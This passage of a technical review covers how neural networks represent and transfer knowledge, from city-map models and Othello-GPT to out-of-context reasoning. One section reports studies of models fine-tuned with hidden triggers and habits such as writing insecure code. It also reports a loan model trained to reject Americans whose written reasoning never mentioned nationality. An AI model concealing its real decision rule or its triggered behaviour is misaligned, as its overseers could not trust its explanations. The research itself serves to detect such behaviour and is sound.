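A linear probe could read the coordinates almost perfectly from the hidden states of the other six single-task models. This is compatible with the threads and clusters in the plots, because a plot of this kind shows only what varies most, while a probe can also read something that varies little. Suppose a hidden state has three entries. The first ranges from −100 to 100 and is used only for the distance task, while the other two contain longitude and latitude on a scale from −1 to 1. On the plot, the cities would form a line. A probe would give the first entry no weight, scale up the other two and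 recover the map.

*Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, a companion paper on the same cities, reports roughly this. All the models had a linear map of the world, and training on several tasks enlarged it until it dominated the hidden states. In the model trained on all seven tasks, a plot of the hidden states resembled a world map even without a probe.

### Comparing two models

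Two networks can represent the same map in different entries of their hidden states, so comparing them entry by entry would be useless. Park used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relations between cities instead. For each model, one makes a table of how similar the hidden states of every two cities are, after subtracting the average hidden state. CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

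CKA = ⟨**K**, **L**⟩ / (‖**K**‖ ‖**L**‖).

Here **K** and **L** are the two tables, ⟨**K**, **L**⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖**K**‖ and ‖**L**‖ are their overall sizes. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale, and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. Rotating or enlarging one model's map does not change the score.

Similarity scores between models trained on different single tasks went as low as 0.48, even excluding the failed crossing model. The distance model was the least similar to the others. With two tasks per model, similarity rose to about 0.85, and a third task added little. This was also true of models with no task in common, such as one trained on distances and angles and another on compass directions and perimeters. Park compared every pair of models with no shared task, which gave 105 pairs of two-task models and 70 of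 three-task models. Different runs on the same two tasks also became more alike, with scores of at least 0.89.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated representations have a CKA score above zero, by an amount that grows roughly with *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of entries in each representation and *n* is the number of items compared. Park used 256 entries per city, from two positions in the text, and about 4,500 cities, so this effect should be no more than about 0.06. All the models have the same width, so the effect would also be the same for each of them and can't explain the increase.

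Moving a group of points as a unit can also change CKA without changing what a network does, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains in a review of criticisms. Park left out one such group, the cities whose numbers began with 0. They formed separate clusters, perhaps because numerical answers never start with a zero.

More importantly, in the formula, the directions in which hidden states vary most contribute most to the tables. If the single-task models already had the map, but it accounted for little of that variation, much of the rise to 0.85 may reflect an increase in the map's share, rather than training on several tasks creating a map that training on one could not.

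### Why more tasks might produce the same map

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained in different ways are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Texts and images correspond to the shadows, and in Park's experiment the locations of the cities correspond to the real things.

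One of their explanations is the *multitask scaling hypothesis*. Let *R*₁ be the set of representations good enough for the first task and *R*₂ the set for the second. A model that does both tasks needs a representation in *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, which can't be larger than *R*₁ alone. Each further task can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so models that can do many tasks have fewer ways to differ. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) turns a related idea, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, into theorems about when a linear transformation can convert one minimal network's representation into another's.

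This doesn't explain why models with no task in common should converge. The representations suitable for distances and angles could form a small set, and those suitable for compass directions and perimeters another, very different one. For the models to converge, both sets have to narrow towards the same representations. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that this happens when the tasks a model learns together cover the whole space of the underlying data. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that models trained on many tasks can recover the hidden variables behind their data if they favour simple solutions, although the result is sensitive to the architecture.

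The city experiment provides unusually well-controlled evidence for the multitask hypothesis, because its models differ only in their tasks and random starting weights. Huh and colleagues had to rely on existing models that differed in many ways. They found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They also found that language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models.

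Since then, Gröger and colleagues have disputed how much models' representations converge. They shuffled the items in one of the two representations to see what score chance would give, and corrected for choosing the best match from many pairs of layers. After these corrections, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The representations still tended to share the same nearest neighbours for each item, but not the distances to them.

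Park describes the city results as only partial evidence for the broader hypothesis, because the models shared one architecture and one kind of data. The experiment also guarantees that there is something to converge on, since a program calculated every answer from the same two coordinates per city, while the facts in ordinary text are not arranged so neatly.

### A hundred new cities

For the main test, Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and called the region Atlantis. Park took a model that had learned all seven tasks on all the real cities and fine-tuned copies of it on one task each, using 100,000 lines that all mentioned at least one Atlantis city. For each copy, the other six tasks were held-out formats for the new cities, although the original model could already do those tasks with the real cities.

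The score for a task with a numerical answer measures how far the errors for Atlantis have fallen towards the normal level:

improvement = log(*E*(before) / *E*(after)) / log(*E*(before) / *E*(old cities)).

Here *E*(before) and *E*(after) are the errors for Atlantis before and after fine-tuning, and *E*(old cities) is the pretrained model's error for the real cities. If the error for Atlantis falls from 1,000 to 100 and the error for the real cities is 10, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the fine-tuned model handles Atlantis as well as the pretrained model handled the real cities. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the score is calculated in a similar way from accuracy.

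When the model learned about Atlantis from angles, the knowledge carried over well to other tasks, but when it learned from distances, it mostly did not. The distances from a new city to three known cities that don't lie on a line are enough to fix its position, so lack of information can't explain the poor transfer. A large language model has even identified a hidden city from its distances to known ones.

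Tasks tended to carry over better if the models trained on them alone had resembled the other single-task models. This relationship was fairly weak but still surprising, because the single-task models were separate from the one that learned about Atlantis, which had started with a single map that all its tasks seemed to use. If that map contained everything relevant about a city, it is hard to see why the geometry that training on distances produces in a different model should matter.

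### When a second task makes things worse

Park next fine-tuned the model on two tasks at once and compared the results with a simple prediction, the *best-teacher model*. It says that two sets of training data together should help a third task as much as the better of the two does alone:

improvement(*j* and *k*) = max(improvement(*j*), improvement(*k*)).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that learning about Atlantis from angles gives an improvement of 0.8 on compass questions, and learning from distances gives 0.1. Training on both should then give 0.8. A result of 0.9 would mean the distances had helped. At 0.4, the model would have done better without the distance data, even though the angle data was the same in both cases.

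Park trained models on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks and tested them on all seven. Models trained on some pairs scored below the prediction on many of the tests, and all of these pairs included distance. The training examples for the two tasks were shuffled together, so the model could not have learned one task and then forgotten it while training on the other. A model with about four times as many parameters showed the same harm, so a simple shortage of capacity is unlikely to be the cause.

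Park fitted a linear probe on 4,000 real cities and used it to locate the Atlantis cities from the model's hidden states. The probe located them fairly well when the fine-tuning had not included distances, but its errors were nearly ten times larger when distances were included. In that case, the hidden states for Atlantis evidently did not hold the coordinates in the directions where the probe had found them for the real cities. In a model trained on the Atlantis cities from the start of pretraining, the same method located them as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean did not make them hard to represent.

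### The shared map and the path of learning

Park proposes that a model can use a shared map to answer questions without storing new knowledge in it. Fine-tuning on distances might put the new cities into "hidden spaces", parts of the hidden state that the model can use for the distance task but does not use for the other tasks.

Suppose that two entries of the hidden state, *x* and *y*, contain the map and that all seven tasks use them. The distance calculation also uses two other entries, *p* and *q*, and places a city at (*x* + *p*, *y* + *q*). For the old cities, *p* and *q* are zero, so anyone examining the model would find one shared map. Suppose a new city is then added at (−350, 350), with all four of its entries starting at zero. Training on distances has to make *x* + *p* equal −350 and *y* + *q* equal 350, but either entry in each sum can change. If *p* and *q* are easier to change,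 *x* and *y* will stay at zero, and the model will get the city's distances right but its angles wrong.

Training on angles would have to change *x* and *y*, because the angle calculation in this example uses only those entries. Adding distance data could then do harm, because training could correct part of each error by changing *p* and *q* and so move the city less on the shared map. This example is hypothetical, since Park has not identified such entries in the trained models.

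If the account is right, the same network can have format-independent knowledge of the cities it saw in pretraining and task-bound knowledge of a city it learned about later. A probe applied to the old cities would not reveal this. Feng and colleagues found something comparable in their work on two-step questions, where the layers of a language model that learned a new fact determined which questions the model could answer with it.

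### Reasons for caution

Park calls the findings correlational. Distance stood out both when models learned a single task and when they learned about Atlantis, but no experiment changed the single-task result to see whether the Atlantis result would change too. Distance is also the only clear case of a "divergent task", so any other peculiarity of distance could explain the results equally well. Crossing had low similarity scores too, but only because the model never learned it when trained on that task alone.

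It is not obvious what that peculiarity would be. A perimeter is just a sum of distances, yet the perimeter task did not cause the damage in any harmful combination, since all of them included distance itself. The cause may lie in how this architecture calculates each answer. Until someone finds it, no one can tell from a description of a new task whether training on it will carry over.

Besides the lines about the new cities, Park's fine-tuning data included 20,000 lines from the original training data, to prevent forgetting, and 256 lines for each of the seven tasks, to keep the model able to do them all. None of these added lines mentioned Atlantis, so they could not reveal the answers. But they made up about 18 percent of the data when the model learned from one task, and they gave it continual practice at using old cities in every task. The good results for angles might have been worse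 without them, though training on distances still did harm despite this practice.

Training on 512 lines at a time instead of 128 made the fine-tuned models considerably worse, even on the task they were learning. The models spelled out each city's number digit by digit, so a new city had no vocabulary entry of its own where training could store its position. Park chose this because real language models often read names in several pieces, and found in early trials that such choices could change the results. It is unknown whether a model with billions of parameters would behave the same way.

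### One picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, had already argued that good performance can hide a badly organised network. Their example is a network that draws a skull by taking the position of each point in the picture and giving the colour there, so the finished picture shows its output for every possible input.

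They compared two such networks. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred new variations from them. The second had an equivalent architecture but started from random weights and was trained with ordinary gradient descent to copy the first network's picture of a skull. The two pictures look the same, but in the bred network left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns are irregular, and their left and right halves match only in the final layer.

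Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one thing, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The ideal opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which stores each regularity once and keeps unrelated ones apart.

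Kumar and colleagues also changed the networks' weights one at a time. In the bred network, changing a single weight could widen the mouth or close an eye while the rest of the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, such changes produced meaningless distortions. This test is closer to the Atlantis experiment than a probe is, because fine-tuning also changes weights. They predicted that fracture would make later learning harder. If a network did arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, a better method learned in calculus would not help it in physics. Similarly, learning the Atlantis cities from distances did little to help the model use them in other tasks.

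However, the trained skull network already looks disorganised before anyone tries to teach it something new, while the seven-task model has a clean map. Training on several tasks seems to have given that model much of the unity that the skull network lacks, yet it could still fail to place new cities on the map. Kumar and colleagues asked whether a network trained on many skulls instead of one would represent their symmetry in a unified way, and left the question open. The city experiment suggests that more varied training can help unify a network's representations without ensuring that new facts are integrated into them.

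Their evidence for fracture in large language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. This is a clear failure to reuse a skill, though it comes from a handful of attempts, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that more training data might only hide the fracture, since the copied skull also looks perfect from the outside. That is possible, but then right answers can't count against their hypothesis. A fairer test would be to teach a model something new through one task and see whether it can use it in others, because the two kinds of network should then behave differently.

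They suspect that learning regularities such as symmetry first matters more than the method of search, so they don't blame gradient descent itself. In the history of the bred skull, symmetry appeared long before the skull did. When earlier researchers ran the same breeding program with a target picture as its goal, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals.

There is also evidence that ordinary training can find well-organised solutions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sequences that combined five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of states would have taken 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would have taken only 10. The models used about 10, even though in some of the experiments they had room for all 242, and they represented each process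 in its own part of the hidden state. Early in training, they tended towards this arrangement even when the processes were not fully independent and it made their predictions worse.

This counts against the idea that gradient descent always produces tangled representations. But Shai and colleagues tested whether models represent separate things separately, and the Atlantis cities raise the opposite problem, since a model seems to represent the same position separately for two uses. A preference for separate representations would not help with that problem and might make it worse.

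Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to encourage unity directly. They trained a second network to compress the main network's internal activity, and penalised the main network when its activity was hard to compress. When dividing numbers modulo 97, small models usually fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty, they learned to solve new ones in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. The method also made the internal patterns of picture-drawing networks visibly more regular. Sheppard and colleagues leave open whether networks trained this way also absorb new information better, which the seven-task model failed to do.

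## A hidden city identified from distances: when knowledge does carry over

Park's small model could learn how far a new city was from others but could use that knowledge for almost nothing else. Two years earlier, much larger models had passed a similar test. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and a place called City 50337. The models could then often identify the place as Paris and pick out a food eaten there.

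### Five cities under code names

The researchers hid five places (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) behind code names made of "City" and five random digits. For each place, they chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away and wrote questions about the distance and compass direction between the two, each in five wordings. With a few comparisons between the hidden places, this made 5,045 examples per place. About half were about direction, although the paper's summary mentions only distances. To keep the models from matching distances they had memorised in pretraining, the researchers added a random error of up to 200 km, converted about half the distances into miles and rounded them to the nearest hundred.

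No example identified the city a code stood for, but every training example and test question included an instruction explaining that the codes belonged to a GPS company and stood for real cities. The models therefore didn't have to discover that City 50337 was another name for a city they knew, only which one.

A model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unnamed city, so the test needed a baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model usually refused to answer open questions, so for those the baseline was how often the fine-tuned model gave the right answer when the researchers asked about the hidden places at random. A model that knew the five cities but not which code stood for which city would score 20 percent on this baseline.

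GPT-3.5 named the right city in 56 percent of its answers. When it had to pick the local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 percent. The food question has two steps, and the model had already learned the second, which links the country to its food, in pretraining. GPT-4 did much better.

The hidden places were all famous because the method failed with less famous ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city.

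Even for Paris, the new knowledge carried over only partly, and GPT-3.5 did not treat City 50337 exactly like Paris. Its answers were typically off by 283 km for distances to cities it had not seen in training. It did worse on cities less than 2,000 km away, probably because its training had included no short distances.

In most of the earlier experiments, models could use information in their input but not in their weights. The reverse happened here. With up to 200 of the training examples in its input and no chance to reason in writing, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models probably identified the city during training, since they seem unable to work it out from remembered examples when asked. Evans, who managed the project, suggests in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that some of the reasoning may happen as the model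 finds a compact way to store its training data. The comparison favours fine-tuning, which used about 25 times as many examples per place. The newer GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with examples in its input, but still worse than the fine-tuned models.

### Coins, functions and hidden variables

In four other tasks, each training example also gave a small piece of evidence about something hidden, and the test asked about the hidden thing itself.

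| Task | Training examples | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of four coins | Describe each coin's bias | Both models knew its direction, but only GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | Write the function in code | GPT-3.5 could do this for most of the simple ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Pick the two out of five | Above the baseline, but poor |
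| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, is odd | Give one variable's value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value a probability of 80 percent |

The results were uneven even within a task. GPT-3.5 wrote the function *x* − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but never seemed to identify *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. Yet it could identify *x* + 883. When it had to combine two functions it had learned separately, it beat the baseline by only 6 points if the task was to apply one after the other and 20 points if the task was to add or subtract them.

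In the coin task, one pair of coins had a bias of either 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the model. Telling these apart with 90 percent reliability takes at least 122 flips, so no model could do it from a few memorised examples. All the models chose 0.8 when asked, but those trained on 0.8 did so with more confidence. The researchers could tell from that difference alone which bias 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on. This shows that the information carried over to the new format, though it would not help a user who asked the question only once.

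### A repeat on a newer model

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and outsiders could not inspect their internals. Treutlein and colleagues repeated only the parity task on open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and both beat the baseline. Wang, Engels and colleagues later ran the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights.

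Almost nothing carried over to the new questions in either task when the model had adapters in every layer. With an adapter in a single layer, it did well on 3*x* + 2, the function Wang and colleagues studied in most detail, and had some success with the cities. They think the single adapter worked better because it was less able to overfit, or fit its training examples in ways that don't help elsewhere. The 2024 result therefore holds in a newer model, but only with some training methods.

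### A fixed vector in the right place

Using a single adapter also made it easier to see what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues recorded what the adapter added to the hidden state at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The 40 additions almost all lay along the same line. In effect, the adapter added multiples of one vector **v**, whatever the text, much as Jang and colleagues had added a single direction to retrieve the capitals. Researchers call such a vector a *steering vector*. Wang and colleagues then trained a vector directly, with no adapter, and added it only at the tokens of the code name. This worked at least as well as the adapter.

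This would explain how training on one task could help with all the others. Gemma's later layers already use its representation of London to answer questions about distance, food or language. If the vector moves the state at "City 12345" to one that these layers process as London, the model can answer all those questions about the city, even though training on distances only had to find the vector.

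The simplest version of this idea predicts that the vector should be the difference between two hidden states:

**v** = **h**(London) − **h**(City 12345).

Adding this difference in the early layers worked well. But the learned vectors pointed in quite different directions from it, and from one another across repeated training runs. So the code name comes to act like the city's real name, but many different vectors seem able to produce this effect, and nobody has explained what they have in common.

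*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests a related idea by training only the vectors for new words. The training sentences state relations such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, and the models are then tested on relations that follow from these, such as *a* < *c*. Because the rest of the network is fixed, any success must come from giving the new words vectors that the existing network can use. The models mostly did better than chance but were not consistently right.

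### Models that describe their own behaviour

The hidden fact can also be a habit of the model itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied *behavioural self-awareness*, a model's ability to describe how it acts without seeing examples of its behaviour in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 500 choices, such as one between a guaranteed $50 and a 50 percent chance of winning $100, in which the right answer was always the riskier option. The examples did not contain words such as "risk".

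When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model said "bold" 54 percent of the time, "aggressive" 23 percent and "reckless" 20 percent. A copy trained to take the safer option always said "cautious". The original GPT-4o gave a mixture, most often "balanced" or "cautious". Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

One question made the models use the trait without naming it. The prompt said that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, and then asked about photosynthesis. Here too, the two kinds of training shifted the language of the answers in opposite directions.

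The term "self-awareness" may overstate the result. When Betley and colleagues asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the risk-trained model tended to call her risk-seeking too, though less strongly than itself. This would be expected if training had simply made the idea of risk more active. The researchers then added questions about six other people to the training data, with the answers the original GPT-4o would give. This almost removed the effect on the model's answers about other people, even those not in the training data, while the model still described itself as a risk-taker. A model can therefore learn to apply a trait specifically to itself, but it may need contrasting examples to do so.

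Wang and colleagues found that a steering vector could also produce the risk results in Gemma. The words most closely aligned with a vector for safe choices included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions". In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the smallest possible adapter, which can add only multiples of one vector in one layer. Models with this adapter described themselves correctly in every answer about risk and in 85 percent of answers about a habit of writing insecure code. They were correct less often about a game in which they had learned to make the user say a secret word (66 percent for "ring" and 56 percent for "spring").

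The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated. Adding the risk vector did little to make a model describe its code as insecure, and the reverse was also true. The models apparently had not learned a general skill of self-report. Each kind of training seems to have activated a different concept that the model could already describe.

### Behaviour that models don't report

In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B to judge loan applications. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision and was rewarded for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. It soon followed this rule for about 99.5 percent of new applicants, but never gave nationality as a reason. For a 65-year-old Canadian whose expenses slightly exceeded his income, it wrote that the deficit was no major concern. When the same man was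 described as American, it called the risk of default relatively high.

This contradicts the work on self-awareness less directly than it may seem to, because the researchers looked at whether the model's reasoning mentioned the rule and did not ask it afterwards how it decides about loans. A chat model is also unlikely to write that it is rejecting someone for being American, so training had almost no such sentences to reinforce. But how often the model mentioned the rule also changed only modestly when the rule was based on more acceptable grounds, such as education.

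A reader of the post suggested another explanation. A model probably already has a concept of unsafe code that fine-tuning only has to activate, but it is unlikely to have an equally simple concept of favouring Canadians. The evidence from steering vectors fits this explanation well.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) tested whether a model could state an arbitrary rule it had been trained to follow. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes for which it chose none of the five rose from 4 percent to about 90 percent. But when asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the model named an average of only 0.16 of the five after training on example recipes and 0.07 after reinforcement learning, down from 0.48 before training. Adding 20 examples of the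 model correctly listing its banned ingredients did not help.

The model still had some access to the rule. Its answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its later recipes with 87.8 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. However, asking the model which ingredients it would use is much closer to asking for a recipe than asking it to list the banned items.

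The model may also have failed because training taught it not to write "garlic", a word that an honest answer requires. When saying what a professional chef would use, it included at least one of the five in only 36 percent of answers after training on recipes, down from 93 percent. By contrast, nothing in the training of Betley and colleagues' models discouraged words like "bold". A rule that bans no words, such as always using an even number of ingredients, would be a better test of whether arbitrary rules are harder to report.

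The conditions that trigger a behaviour seem especially hard for models to describe. Some of Betley and colleagues' models took risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes recognise that they had a trigger but could not say what it was. Wang and colleagues' Gemma model followed its trigger almost perfectly, but did worse than before training when asked whether it had one. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a more reliable way to get fine-tuned models to report what they have learned, but the models still often named the right behaviour and invented a condition for it, such as a greeting in Spanish.

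Evidence from ordinary models also suggests that these reports draw on general concepts. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to a user who disagreed. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when the models could see the test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but did little to help it predict the rest of its behaviour.

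### Two distance experiments compared

The two experiments with cities differ in several ways, and only some of the differences have had any test:

| Difference | Hidden cities | Atlantis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Very large | Six small layers | GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5, but a small model four times larger did no better |
| The place | A famous city with a new name | A new city | GPT-3.5 took Ankara for Istanbul |
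| Other knowledge | Countries, foods and much else | Seven geometric tasks | None |
| Training questions | Distances and directions | Distances, alone or with another task | Adding other tasks did not stop distances doing harm in the small model |
| Layers that could change | Unknown | All | In Gemma, changing one layer worked much better than changing all |

The most plausible explanation is that the model already had a representation of Paris. A large model's representation of a famous city gives right answers in every task, so the model only has to work out from the distances which city it is. It has no such representation of a city in Atlantis, so training has to build one, and answering distance questions doesn't require the parts that only other tasks use.

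The mistake about Ankara supports this. If GPT-3.5 had calculated a position from the distances and then looked for the nearest city, distances to nearby Turkish towns should have led it to Ankara. It seems to have chosen among familiar cities, strongly preferring the best known. That method works when the answer is Paris, but it can't place a city the model has never heard of.

The Atlantis test also requires more precision. GPT-3.5's typical error of 283 km is small enough to tell Paris from Tokyo or Lagos. But the Atlantis cities cluster around one point, with a standard deviation of three degrees, or roughly 300 km, in each direction. A 283 km error would make it hard to tell most of them apart, let alone calculate the angles between them. The need for precision can't be the whole explanation, since Park's model placed the same cities fairly well after training on other tasks.

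Two experiments that neither study ran would help separate the effect of model size from the effect of familiarity with the place. One would train a large model on distances to an invented island, then ask it for angles and directions. The other would give an old city in Park's small model a second number, train the model on distances to the city under that number, and test whether it could then use the number in the other tasks.

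However, size and familiarity were not enough for Gemma, which has 12 billion parameters and certainly knows Tokyo. When fine-tuning could change every layer, what it learned about the hidden city was almost useless for other questions. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting, which other training settings might have avoided. Still, the result resembles what Park proposed for the small model, in which a shared representation exists but training bypasses it. Park did not try limiting fine-tuning to one layer, or to a vector at the new city's name, so even the small model might have been able to add Atlantis to its shared representation.

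## Orbits and board games: does accurate prediction give a reusable world model?

GPT-3.5 could turn distances into an answer about food because it had already learned a representation of Paris from human writing. A model trained only to predict the next move in a game or the next position of a planet has no such background, so any representation it has of the board or the force of gravity must come from learning to predict. Researchers have found such representations in some of these models, but they disagree about whether the models can use them for new tasks.

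### A board behind the moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. On each move, a player places a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, without the board or the rules.

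In new games, the model's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. The model can't have done this by memorising games. When the researchers removed every game that opened with C5 from its training data, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. Linear probes misclassified more than 20 percent of the squares, while a probe with two layers misclassified as few as 1.7 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the model records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear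 probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6 percent of the squares correctly.

Both groups also edited this board to test whether the model uses it. Li and colleagues changed the hidden states until their probe decoded a different colour for one disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Without the edit, the average would have been 2.68. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector to the hidden state at each layer.

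So Othello-GPT has a representation of the board and uses it to predict legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board's layout from lists of moves.

The model may not always use its board representation to predict moves, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the model sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. They suspect that it uses a shortcut when the board is nearly full and most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the board representation still changed the model's predictions in these late positions.

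### Many small rules

Othello-GPT seems to update the board using many narrow rules, although a short program could do so by applying the same rule in every direction from every square. For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained over 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a single pattern, such as a certain diagonal, that makes a particular move legal.

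To test the rules, the researchers switched off the neurons associated with a pattern and measured how often the probability of the move fell to less than a hundredth of its former value. Excluding squares near the centre, this happened in 7.7 percent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76 percent of those where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe. But in most positions the move stayed fairly likely, so other mechanisms must contribute.

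These findings are consistent with the earlier ones. Although hundreds of local rules put the board together, the result is a single board that any task could use. The neurons that turn patterns into legal moves are closer to task-specific lookup, because a neuron that detects when a diagonal makes H3 legal doesn't help with counting discs.

### Two games on one board

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested whether a model could use one internal representation of the board for two games. They trained models on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant, such as one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. They then edited the model's representation of the board during a game of the variant, using vectors from a probe trained on ordinary Othello. This worked nearly as well as using vectors from a probe trained on the variant.

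Another variant kept the same rules but scrambled the names of the squares. A single rotation of the hidden states converted one game's representation into the other's. When the model read moves from ordinary Othello and the researchers applied the rotation partway through, it predicted the corresponding moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly. The representation evidently doesn't depend on the squares' names.

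The same moves sometimes produce different boards in different games. For a variant in which only the outermost trapped discs change colour, Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the two sets of rules to a few components in the middle layers. The model uses shared machinery for what the games have in common and a small amount of extra machinery for the differences.

This is good evidence for a reusable state, but the models trained on both games from the start. Park's city model had also trained on all seven of its tasks, and its clean map did not guarantee that it could use new cities in all of them. A harder test is to give a new task to a model that has learned only to predict.

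### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed such a test. A few examples of a new task fit many different rules, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some kinds of rule over others. Suppose a model has learned the Othello board and uses that knowledge to learn new tasks. After a few examples of a task that depends only on the board, it should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board.

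The *inductive bias probe* is not a probe in the sense used so far, because it never reads the hidden states. It has four steps:

1. Invent a task by giving every true state, such as every board, a random answer of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples of this task.
3. Record the copy's answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, and compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

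Accuracy would be meaningless here, because the examples don't determine the answer for a state that the model hasn't seen. Instead, the researchers calculate two scores. Let φ(*x*) be the true state behind input *x*, and let *m*(*x*) be the fine-tuned model's answer. Then

R-IB = P[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)],

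where the probabilities are over pairs of inputs and invented tasks. R-IB measures whether the model respects the state, by treating inputs with the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states.

For a small example, imagine a walker on a line who starts at position 1. R means a step to the right and S means staying put. The walks R and RS both end at position 2, while RR and RRS end at position 3. With two states there are four possible tasks, and a model might give these made-up answers:

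| Task: answer for position 2, position 3 | R | RS | RR | RRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

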